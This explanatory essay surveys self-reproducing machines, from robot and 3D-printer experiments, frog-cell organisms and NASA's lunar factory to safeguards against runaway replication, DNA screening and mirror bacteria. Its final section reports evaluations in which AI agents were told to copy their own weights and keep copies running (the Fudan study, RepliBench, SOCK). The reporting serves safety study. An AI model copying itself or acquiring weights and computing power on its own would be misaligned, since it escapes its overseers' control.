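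These experiments are mainly about growth and repair, but one comes close to reproduction. A finished robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and held up the centre of a group of six loose bars while they closed into a new tetrahedron. The researchers tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and after the last change, three of ten attempts succeeded. The new robot still lacked the seventh bar. People make the bars, and the materials for each one cost more than $200.

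The survey *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* likewise found that self-reproducing robots were not yet fully autonomous and typically needed ready-made building blocks. On NASA's scale, all of these robots are still at the first stage, though none passes on its own program, as that stage requires.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, went part of the way to NASA's third stage. Its 3D printers melt plastic and lay it down in thin layers, following a digital file. Bowyer (2006), in *John von Neumann and the Universal Constructor*, described von Neumann's idea as "a self-copying manufacturing machine". An early RepRap could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. In May 2008 the team finished a printer with plastic parts made by an earlier one, and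 the new printer soon made a part for a third.

Counting parts overstates how close this came to full closure. The missing half included the motors and electronics, without which the plastic parts do nothing, and a person had to assemble everything.

Yet RepRap follows von Neumann's scheme more closely than the cube robots do in how it handles information. Its files are a separate description that the printer interprets and a computer copies without interpreting. If a user improves a bracket and shares the file, later printers built from it have the new bracket, and so do the printers that people make with those. People and their computers serve as the copier and controller, and people also do the constructor's assembly work.

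### Frog cells that gather frog cells

Living material can supply much more of what a copy needs. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos and let them stick together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Over several days, each ball grew beating hairs on its surface and started to swim. The researchers put 12 balls into a dish 60 millimetres wide with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could become swimming balls within five days. The researchers then moved these offspring to a new dish with fresh cells.

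In four of five trials the process produced one generation, and in the fifth it produced two. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, so the parents' movement was necessary. Tripling the density of loose cells barely changed the size of the offspring.

To get more generations, the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most successful simulated designs and tests them again. It found a C-shaped body that traps loose cells in its mouth. When they shaped real tissue this way, the average number of generations rose from 1.2 to 3 and the maximum from 2 to 4, though they ran only three trials with the new shape.

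The C-shaped parents had round offspring, so the one feature the computer had designed was not heritable. The offspring's DNA came from the loose cells, each of which already contained a frog genome, so a mutation in a parent's DNA would not reach its offspring. As *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out, the same unaltered genome can lead to a tadpole or to one of these swimming balls, depending on the cells' surroundings. The parents contribute by bringing cells together, which changes those surroundings.

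Some developmental biologists object that the balls are neither robots nor engineered, because this kind of embryo tissue is a standard laboratory preparation called an animal cap. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston accepts that the objection has merit but considers it a narrow view of the work. What the balls are called matters less than the supply of parts. A frog stem cell can develop, stick to its neighbours and grow hairs without instructions from the parent, which makes it a far more capable part than a girder or a motor.

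| Machine | Where the description is | What does the building | What people supply | Copying achieved | What the copy inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | None, the linked pair is the pattern | Shaking and the blocks' shapes | Finished blocks and shaking | Repeated copying, with no count of generations | The order of the blocks |
| Griffith's tiles | None, the string is the pattern | The tiles' latches and circuits | Programmed tiles | Copies of a five-tile string | The order of the tiles |
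| Zykov's cubes | A preset program | The robot | Motorised cubes with processors | One copy in about 2.5 minutes | A shape |
| RepRap | Digital files | The printer and a person | Plastic, motors, electronics, metal parts and labour | A second printer, which printed a part for a third | A description, with people's help |
| Abdel-Rahman's robots | A central computer | The robot | Finished modules | One copy, in simulation | A shape |
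| Kriegman's frog cells | DNA in every loose cell | The parents gather cells, which then develop | Living stem cells and fresh dishes | 1 or 2 generations, or up to 4 from C-shaped parents | Neither DNA nor a designed shape |
| Wyder's bars | The operator's knowledge and some stored movements | The bars, under a person's control | Motorised bars with batteries | Three assisted tetrahedra in ten attempts | A shape |

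### NASA's factory on the Moon

The lunar factory in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a chapter of a NASA study, would have supplied far more of its own needs than any of these machines. NASA was interested because launching equipment is expensive, and a factory that made more factories would need only one delivery.

In one of the study's two designs, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, complete factories build complete copies of themselves. In one plan, each factory makes three copies and then switches to useful products, so after three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. Each factory might need power in the gigawatt range, about as much as a large power station supplies.

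The other design grows from a 100-tonne "seed". Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how it would work:

1. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs.
2. Mining robots dig soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the useful elements with the help of hydrofluoric acid.
3. A fabrication section casts metal and basalt into parts and finishes them with lasers.
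4. Robots assemble the parts into new machines and install them at the edge of the factory.
5. A roof of solar cells, 3 to 4 metres above the ground, spreads as the factory grows.

A year after landing, the seed would be a working disc 120 metres across, able to make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year. Estimates of the equipment's mass ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, and the designers settled on 100 partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. They estimated that a description of the system, including maps of the site, would take 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card.

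To estimate closure, the designers worked out how much soil the factory would have to process. Let O be the share of some element in the factory, I its share in lunar soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The soil needed per kilogram of factory is

R = O / (E × I)

The designers used an extraction efficiency of E = 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so a factory that is 10% aluminium needs only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply it. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that is just 0.1% copper would need 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The same soil can yield every element in turn, so the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil the factory needs in total.

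| Materials in the factory | Soil for full closure, per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|
| 84 elements, in the proportions that US industry used | 2,984 kg |
| 28 elements, based on average US consumption | 1,631 kg |
| 18 elements, chosen for the lunar design | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90% closure. The last few per cent cost so much more that the designers suggested importing 5 to 10% of the mass from Earth. These imports, which they called "vitamin parts", would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

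These figures cover chemical elements, not parts, so a factory with enough silicon may still be unable to make a computer chip. The study also quotes a range of 90 to 96% for closure in space manufacturing, but that range came from studies of factories that made other products and did not reproduce. No one had shown that a self-reproducing factory could reach 96%.

Later designers have tried to narrow the gap. Freitas and Merkle describe a volunteer project that aimed for 99% by weight before tackling the rest. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed ten basic materials that could provide all the functions of a robotic spacecraft, though his scheme still imports chemicals such as salt from Earth.

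The study also considered a factory whose computer only relayed commands from workers on Earth, and even one with people living in it. Either factory could have complete closure of matter while depending on people for information.

### How fast the factory could grow

The study's headline claim was that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in just 10 years, and more than 4 billion tonnes in 18, roughly what all human industry then produced. The table behind these claims makes them less impressive:

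| Working years | Calendar years | Output with plain doubling, tonnes a year | Output with "fast" growth, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

The claims are in working years, each of which equals two calendar years in the table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The claims also rely on the faster of two growth rules.

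With plain doubling, each factory spends a year on its own copy, and there are N factories after 1 + log₂ N years, where the extra year is for setting up. With fast growth, all the factories work together on the next one. If one factory takes a year to build a copy, two take half a year and three take a third of a year, so the time to reach N factories is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, the number of factories therefore multiplies by about 2.72 each year instead of 2. Over 18 working years, this difference makes the output 281 times as large. The fast rule assumes that any number of factories can share a job without interfering with each other, which the designers described as the optimum case.

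Space also limits growth. On a flat surface, a factory with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put a copy. Once the inner factories are surrounded, the group grows only at its edge, which is much slower than doubling. The designers replied that channels for materials and signals could keep the inner factories useful.

Imports may be a tighter limit than either. Let M be the mass of a factory, C its closure by mass and V the mass of imports that arrive each year. However fast the factories could otherwise work,

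copies per year ≤ V / ((1 − C) × M)

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If 40 tonnes arrive each year, the factories can make at most ten copies a year between them. Starting from one factory that could double every year, the numbers are:

| After | No import limit | 96% closure, 40 tonnes a year | 99% closure, 40 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16 | 16 | 16 |
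| 5 years | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 76 | 224 |

Better closure raises the limit, but growth still changes from doubling to a fixed number of copies each year. If each factory also needed 100 kilograms of imported spares a year for repairs, 400 factories would use up the whole 40 tonnes and growth would stop. Unless closure is complete, exponential growth can continue only if imports grow too, so whoever controls the imports can limit growth.

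### Factories that build factories on Earth

Since 2025, several researchers have estimated how fast industry on Earth could expand if AI and robots did all the work. The world economy already makes its own machines, so at this scale most of the problem of supplying parts disappears, and the remaining task is to replace human workers.

*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by the research group Forethought, describes industrial growth that starts with AI directing human workers. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The essay tentatively suggests that robots able to build more robots could double their number in about a year with current physical technology,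 given plenty of AI labour to do the thinking.

Growth might then speed up as the robots improved. A reader discussing *The industrial explosion* quotes the essay's estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doublings take a year each and this pattern continues, the doubling times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years with one doubling at each growth rate, or 10 years with five. The formula gives an infinite number of robots by then, so some physical limit must end the pattern earlier. Another commenter mentions a historical comparison that suggests about thirtyfold growth before a bottleneck, but puts less weight on it than on the study of particular bottlenecks.

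Damon Binder reached a similar starting speed by a different method. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others to make its products. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He estimates that if labour were free, the economy could double about once a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. He does not think scarce raw materials would be a hard barrier. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both depend on machines already being able to replace human workers throughout industry.

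Davidson and MacAskill go further in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discussing a case for doubling times of a week. The final phase they describe relies on atomically precise manufacturing, which would build products by placing individual atoms or molecules, but no general-purpose factory of this kind exists.

Energy requirements are one reason to doubt very short doubling times. A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that the essay underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for a factory that runs on solar panels. In NASA's lunar design, for example, the solar roof makes up 22 of the seed's 100 tonnes and supplies the energy for one copy in a working year. A 100-tonne seed made entirely of solar roof would have only about 4.5 times the power, so it would still need about 80 days of sunlight to collect the energy for a copy. To collect enough in a week, it would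 need about 11 times as much power from each tonne of roof, or parts that take far less energy to make. Better technology than that of 1980 could provide some of this improvement, but the energy needed to make the panels still sets a minimum doubling time.

Current growth in robot production differs from self-reproduction because people run the factories. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, though it started from almost nothing. At that pace, it would pass the 2025 figure for arms in about two and a half years. Epoch AI assumes that people will keep running the factories. It leaves out the possible effect of robots building robots because that would begin only after many capable robots were already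 at work.

Experience with robots suggests that technology can spread slowly even when it works. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls a robotics company whose machines already worked well. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. The speaker thinks the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and low profit margins are more likely causes than the lack of a hardware breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will need years to replace most taxis.

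Supporters of the faster estimates can answer that engineering and maintenance are labour, which they expect AI to make cheap. That answer is less convincing for the time needed to build a factory, and it does not address parts that only a few specialised plants can make. The import limit applies to those parts too. If robots could build everything in a robot except its computer chips, their numbers could grow no faster than the supply of chips allowed.

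## Safety by keeping part of the reproductive cycle out of the machine

If robots cannot make their own chips, whoever supplies the chips can stop them from multiplying. Engineers who feared runaway machines proposed creating this kind of dependence deliberately. In von Neumann's analysis, a machine needs a description, a constructor, a copier and a supply of parts to reproduce, so engineers could prevent reproduction by withholding any one of them.

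### The fear of runaway machines

In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities. He thought it might end economic hardship, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", as Freitas and Merkle quote him. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about much smaller machines. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised *molecular nanotechnology*, which means building things by placing individual molecules. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

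Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tested the warning with numbers. He assumed that the machines would consume living matter, which supplies both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. His fastest plausible case runs as follows:

1. A minimal machine has about 70 million atoms. Its arms can place about a million a second, so it needs roughly 100 seconds to build a copy.
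2. It weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines.
3. If every new component goes to work at once, the total mass after *t* seconds is M = M₀e^(*t*/100), where M₀ is the starting mass. The mass has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², which takes 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

If each machine has to be complete before it starts building, the same growth takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

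Freitas then considered what would slow the machines down. Wind would take more than three weeks to carry them around the world from a single release site, though someone who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Heat is harder to avoid, because he expected the machines to give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. To keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, they would have to slow down when they reached 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Machines that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months. Machines that worked faster would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

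These figures describe a machine that nobody knows how to build, and Freitas thought such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident. The reassuring conclusion depends on the 100-megajoule figure. At a thousandth of that energy, the last doubling could take only about 1,000 seconds without boiling the machines' food supply, though he knew of no design that efficient. Early detection also helps only if someone has a defence ready.

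*Realization*, the part of NASA's 1980 study about next steps, had already judged self-reproducing factories on Earth less practical than those in space, and "possibly even undesirable". It recommended that the first one be fairly close to Earth, partly so that people could intervene if necessary.

### Instructions sent from outside

People can intervene in a single factory by visiting it, but a large population of small machines would need a signal. Freitas and Merkle list an external shutdown signal among the possible controls, but it has to reach every machine. Suppose a signal stops 999,000 of a million machines. The 1,000 survivors need only ten doublings to restore the population. If they survived because their receivers were faulty, and their offspring inherit the fault, a second signal will stop none of them.

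In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle arrived at a design in which a machine with a faulty receiver cannot build anything. His first motive was simplicity. He began with a molecular machine that had its own computer and received instructions as pressure waves in the surrounding liquid, which reduced the memory it needed. By the end of the year he had moved the whole computer outside the machine. According to Freitas and Merkle, he called the remaining constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to follow a command such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

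In this *broadcast architecture*, one central computer holds the description and works out the building steps. It sends them one at a time to all the constructors, which carry them out together. If each constructor builds another, the cycle is

N constructors + 1 description → 2N constructors + 1 description

The constructors don't need a copier because the description stays in the computer. They stop building if the computer stops sending instructions. An operator can also switch them to a different product by sending different instructions.

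Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends messenger RNA to as many as ten million ribosomes. The comparison describes the flow of instructions well but is misleading about safety, because a cell copies its nucleus when it divides. Broadcasting makes reproduction controllable only if the transmitter does not reproduce along with the constructors.

One objection is that constructors might still inherit changes. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even from a perfect description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Freitas and Merkle report both objections, which apply to any safeguard that protects only the description. In a broadcast system, however, faulty arms still cannot build anything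 without instructions. The fault might spoil products or spread through the population, but the operator can stop further copying by ending the transmissions.

Theft is a more serious problem. A stolen constructor is of little use without instructions, but anyone within range could record the transmitted instructions and replay them to it. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) therefore suggests encrypting the transmissions. Encryption protects against eavesdroppers, but not against someone who takes over the transmitter.

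### Parts that the machine cannot make

Designers can also leave the description in the machine and withhold something it needs for building. Freitas and Merkle call this the *vitamin architecture*, after the nutrients that people need but cannot make. The lunar factory imported "vitamin parts" as an engineering compromise, but here the dependence is deliberate. In both cases, the supply limits growth, and if deliveries stop, reproduction stops once the stock runs out.

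A scheme called exponential assembly combines this safeguard with broadcasting. Robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, so their number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until the surfaces are full. The arms cannot make their own parts, which come from the process used to make computer chips, and they depend on outside power and control signals. Freitas and Merkle note that an arm that got loose could do nothing.

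Biologists have tried making living cells depend on nutrients they can't make themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe a gut bacterium, meant as a treatment, from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. It can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours without it. However, thymidine occurs naturally, so the bacterium might find some elsewhere. An artificial nutrient avoids this problem. In 2015 two American teams reported strains of *E. coli* that needed an amino acid not found in nature, and tests on about 100 billion cells found none that could grow without it.

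A bacterium might still lose such a dependence through mutation, so the safest nutrient is one that the cell uses in many places. If losing the dependence required changes in three separate genes, each with a one-in-a-million chance per division, all three would occur in the same division about once in 10¹⁸ divisions. This estimate holds only if the mutations are independent and no single mutation has the same effect as all three.

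No such calculation applies to a person who can make the missing nutrient. The only barrier is then the secrecy or difficulty of the recipe, and that barrier is low if the nutrient is an ordinary chemical product. Merkle still thought this kind of dependence was worth insisting on. Asked whether people should give up machines that can reproduce by themselves in nature, he said it "looks like a fine thing to relinquish".

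### A description that errors destroy

Some machines may have to carry their own description, for example because they work out of range of any transmitter. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, considered them in guidelines that it began drafting at a 1999 workshop with Drexler and Merkle. It proposes storing the description in a code such that "any error in copying randomizes and thus destroys the decoded information". The aim is to prevent evolution, which needs small changes that leave most of the machine working.

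Von Neumann's copier can duplicate an encrypted description as easily as a plain one, and only the constructor needs the key.

If the eight parts of the kinematic machine are numbered in the order of the earlier table, 5 is a girder, 6 a fusing organ, 7 a cutting organ and 8 a muscle. The description 5586 then lists two girders, a muscle and a fusing organ. If the copier changes the last digit to 7, the offspring gets a cutting organ in place of the fusing organ but is otherwise the same, which is the kind of change evolution works with.

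To encrypt 5586, multiply it by 1,469, divide by 9,973 and keep the remainder, which is 8028. To decrypt, multiply by 3,571 and again keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973. Changing one digit of the encrypted number now has a very different effect:

| Stored number | Decrypted | What the constructor reads |
|---|---|---|
| 8028 (correct) | 5586 | girder, girder, muscle, fusing organ |
| 8029 | 9157 | nothing usable, since there is no part 9 |
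| 8038 | 1404 | nothing usable, since there is no part 0 |
| 8128 | 3658 | inhibitory organ, fusing organ, girder, muscle |

The last error still produces a readable list, but the list has little to do with the original. If an error turned a longer description, of 10,000 digits, into random digits, the list would be readable only if every digit named a part. The chance of that is 0.8 to the power 10,000, or about one in 10⁹⁶⁹. Very few of the readable lists would describe a working machine.

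This works only if the code scrambles the description as a whole. If it scrambled four digits at a time, an error would spoil one small group and leave the rest intact, and in the payload's description such a change could be heritable. Some secure ciphers are even worse for this purpose, because changing one stored digit changes only one decrypted digit. Designers would therefore have to choose the cipher for its effect on errors, not just for secrecy.

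The method also makes every copying error fatal, so the machines would need a very accurate copier.

A *checksum* is simpler. The designer calculates a number from the description and stores it alongside, and the machine repeats the calculation before building. If the results differ, it stops. But if the checking device breaks, the machine may build from a faulty description. An encrypted machine is safer in this respect, because it cannot build at all if its decoder breaks.

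Designers may get some protection without either method. Yudkowsky argues that organisms are easy to change because they evolved through small changes, while human designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily. It follows that designers should not use evolutionary algorithms for a machine that must not evolve. Merkle also advised against letting machines exchange parts of their descriptions, as organisms do through sex.

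Encryption does not stop deliberate redesign. Someone who knows the two multipliers in the example can decrypt 8028, change 5586 to 5587 and encrypt the result as 9497. The offspring will have a cutting organ, and the altered description will be as well protected against errors as the original. A stolen machine also contains whatever its constructor needs for decryption, so a skilled thief might recover the key.

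### Factories that never copy themselves

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed self-reproducing machines. He and Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that machines without this ability would be simpler and more efficient. In their alternative, small specialised tools sit in fixed places in a factory, as on an assembly line. Some join molecules into small blocks, and others join these into larger ones. The Foresight Institute says that a tool taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from more serious issues.

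There is a good engineering case for keeping part of the reproductive cycle out of the machine. A machine that can reproduce in the wild must find and process food, navigate and protect itself, and none of this helps it make a product. Freitas and Merkle similarly argue that medical devices would be simpler if a factory made them and they could not reproduce in the body.

*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post, responds to the charge that the change of position was largely political and that people would still need self-reproducing machines to defend themselves against hostile ones. It grants that the political case is compelling but argues that the engineering reasons are solid too. The objection about defence is harder to answer. Jacobstein thinks tightly controlled self-reproducing systems may be needed to respond quickly to an attack, although he wants ordinary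 manufacturing to do without them.

A factory that doesn't copy itself may still be part of a larger system that does, such as an industrial economy. The safeguard therefore lets industry grow and only prevents a machine from completing the reproductive cycle alone.

It also has little bearing on what the factory makes. Jacobstein expects the main danger to come from products, including large quantities of cheap weapons. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* goes further, calling self-replication a poor criterion for judging how likely a system is to run out of control or be hijacked. Experience with microbes gives this view some support. People have used yeast to make bread and beer for thousands of years, and drug makers have used engineered bacteria to produce human insulin since 1982. Those organisms reproduce freely when fed but compete badly in the wild. A fuller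 test would cover where a machine can reproduce, what it consumes and what keeps its numbers down.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, the constructor is already widespread, since any suitable cell will read a viral genome. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are also public. Safeguards can still act at one step, the conversion of a sequence into a molecule, because most laboratories order their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of hazardous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything that matches.

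In 2018 the companies in the industry's voluntary screening group covered about 80% of the commercial market, but outsiders could not confirm that members were screening properly. Screening is also complicated because customers do not want to reveal their designs and a readable list of hazards would help people seeking to cause harm. The MIT Media Lab describes a system that compares orders and hazards in encrypted form, so that even someone who broke into several of its servers would learn nothing. Its designers left out any fragment that matches a known harmless sequence and projected about one chance false alarm in all of 2030. Authorised laboratories would receive certificates that let them order sequences the system otherwise blocks.

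Rules on screening DNA orders have lagged behind the technology. In 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. His administration's AI plan that July again called for making screening a condition of federal funding, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and early in 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

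A determined customer may look for a supplier that does not screen, since funding conditions do not bind private buyers or national laws companies abroad. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so screening has to be built into the equipment too. AI design programs create a further difficulty because they can produce new sequences that are not in a database of known hazards. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins. The team had warned the software's developers before publishing, and the updated software caught most of the versions that seemed likely to work. Screening makes misuse harder and leaves a record of who ordered what, but it has to keep changing as design tools improve.

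### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. They included Craig Venter and John Glass, whose institute made the first bacterium with a synthetic genome, and Kate Adamala, who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Immune systems and antibiotics depend largely on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium. Phages could not multiply inside it either, because its ribosomes could not make their proteins.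 Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants without the controls that limit ordinary bacteria.

The vitamin architecture looks unreliable as a way to contain mirror bacteria. Most food has the wrong handedness to feed them, but the scientists concluded that they might live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists also doubted that built-in safeguards would be enough, because errors could disable the safeguards and other people could build mirror bacteria without them.

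The strongest barrier at present is the lack of a constructor. An ordinary cell could not read a mirror genome, and no mirror cell exists to start the cycle. In 2024 the scientists estimated that the ability to make a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They propose, in effect, that no one build the first one.

Much of the later debate, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, has been about which steps towards a mirror cell to rule out. The scientists did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it would make mirror proteins much easier to produce but would also be the core of the missing constructor. Some chemists think that restrictions now would hold back useful research because of a distant and uncertain danger. Supporters of an early limit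 can answer that it has few drawbacks while nobody has a mirror cell, and that once one existed, obtaining a copy would be far easier than making the first.

### Error, theft and intent

These safeguards protect against different things. Copying mistakes, stolen machines, and skilled groups that want to build something dangerous are separate problems.

| Safeguard | Against error | Against theft | Against intent |
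|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Strong, since construction stops without the signal | Good if the thief gets only constructors | None against whoever runs the transmitter |
| Withheld parts or nutrients | Strong if nature does not supply them and mutation cannot remove the need | Good until the stolen stock runs out | Weak if the group can make them |
| Encrypted description | Strong for copying errors, none for faults that arms pass on | Weak, since the machine has to be able to decrypt it | None |
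| Factory that cannot copy itself | Strong | Good for single tools, weak for a whole factory | Weak, since the group can design something else |
| DNA screening | Catches mistaken orders | Good against someone who has only a sequence | Partial, and only where every supplier screens |
| No mirror cell | Strong while none exists | Strong while none exists | Good while the first is hard to build |

Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He also doubts that bans would work, because one that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because they need rare materials such as enriched uranium, which is in effect a vitamin part that governments can withhold. Molecular machines could use carbon instead. Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to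 block the research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences.

That argument is strongest where the materials are common, many groups have the skills and a defence is plausible. It is weaker for mirror bacteria because few laboratories could attempt to make them, each would need years of specialised work, and nobody has shown how to protect whole ecosystems from them. Even a ban that some people eventually broke could delay their creation.

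To counter deliberate misuse of self-replicating machines, Jacobstein proposes monitoring for outbreaks and preparing something like an immune system to disable them. He admits that an attacker might turn such a system against its owners, much as the body attacks itself in autoimmune disease.

Combining safeguards helps most against accidents. If a machine has three, and each fails independently once in a thousand cases, all three fail together once in a billion. A trillion machines would still have about 1,000 such failures, so very large populations need more safeguards or more reliable ones. Freitas and Merkle think designers could add dozens and make a malfunction as unlikely as they wished. But the probabilities can be multiplied this way only if the failures have separate causes. One dishonest operator who controls the transmitter, the encryption key and the stock of vitamin parts can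 defeat all three safeguards, so they protect against such a person only if different people control them.

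## AI systems that copy themselves or build a successor

An AI model consists of files, which an ordinary computer can copy without error. AI systems can therefore complete the copying step of reproduction far more easily than physical machines can, and they can use existing computers for much of the rest.

Most of the research concerns *agents*. An agent combines a language model, which produces text, with a program that carries out some of that text as commands on a computer and returns the results to the model. Von Neumann's parts have rough counterparts in such a system:

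| Von Neumann's part | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Description, φ | The model's weights, the program around the model and its written instructions |
| Copier, B | The computer's ordinary means of copying files |
| Constructor, A | A computer, with software that loads the files and starts them running |
| Controller, C | The agent, a person or management software, whichever decides when to copy and start |
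| Payload, D | Tools and stored notes that copying does not require |
| Loose parts | Free memory, storage, processor time and electricity |

The weights make up most of the description. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in 72 minutes.

An AI agent that copies itself doesn't make its own chips or power, so it is more like a virus than a bacterium. The supply of computers limits how many copies can run, just as the supply of loose parts limits the number of von Neumann's kinematic machines.

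Another difference is that software can be copied exactly. A computer can check a copied file against a checksum and copy it again if anything has changed, so the thousandth generation can be identical to the first. Random copying errors, which von Neumann expected to supply variation, therefore hardly matter. Heritable changes come instead from further training or edits to the program and instructions, and people or the agent itself can select those edits.

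Many agents also don't store the weights of the model they use. They send text over the internet to a company's computers, which run the model and send back its output. Copying such an agent's files creates a second program that uses the same model, but it doesn't copy the model itself.

### Tests that asked for a copy

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They took two models whose weights anyone can download, gave each the tools to operate a computer, and told it to make a separate, running copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 systems succeeded in a follow-up in March 2025.

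These agents had direct access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. The results show that the models could work through a series of technical steps when told to. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, also object that such experiments often do not require the copy to last, and take too little account of the cost and scarcity of computing power.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (April 2025) covers more of the problem, with separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. But a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of passing.

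Testing the steps separately also makes the process look easier than it is. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its self-copying tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

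SOCK is a smaller test, with five tasks that range from copying a file to placing a copy in a neighbouring, isolated environment. Some tasks require a process that keeps running or restarts on a schedule. Eight models tried each task once and passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The tasks did not require a copy to make another copy, or an agent to obtain money or computing power. An agent could pass some tasks using a harmless program instead of a copy of itself.

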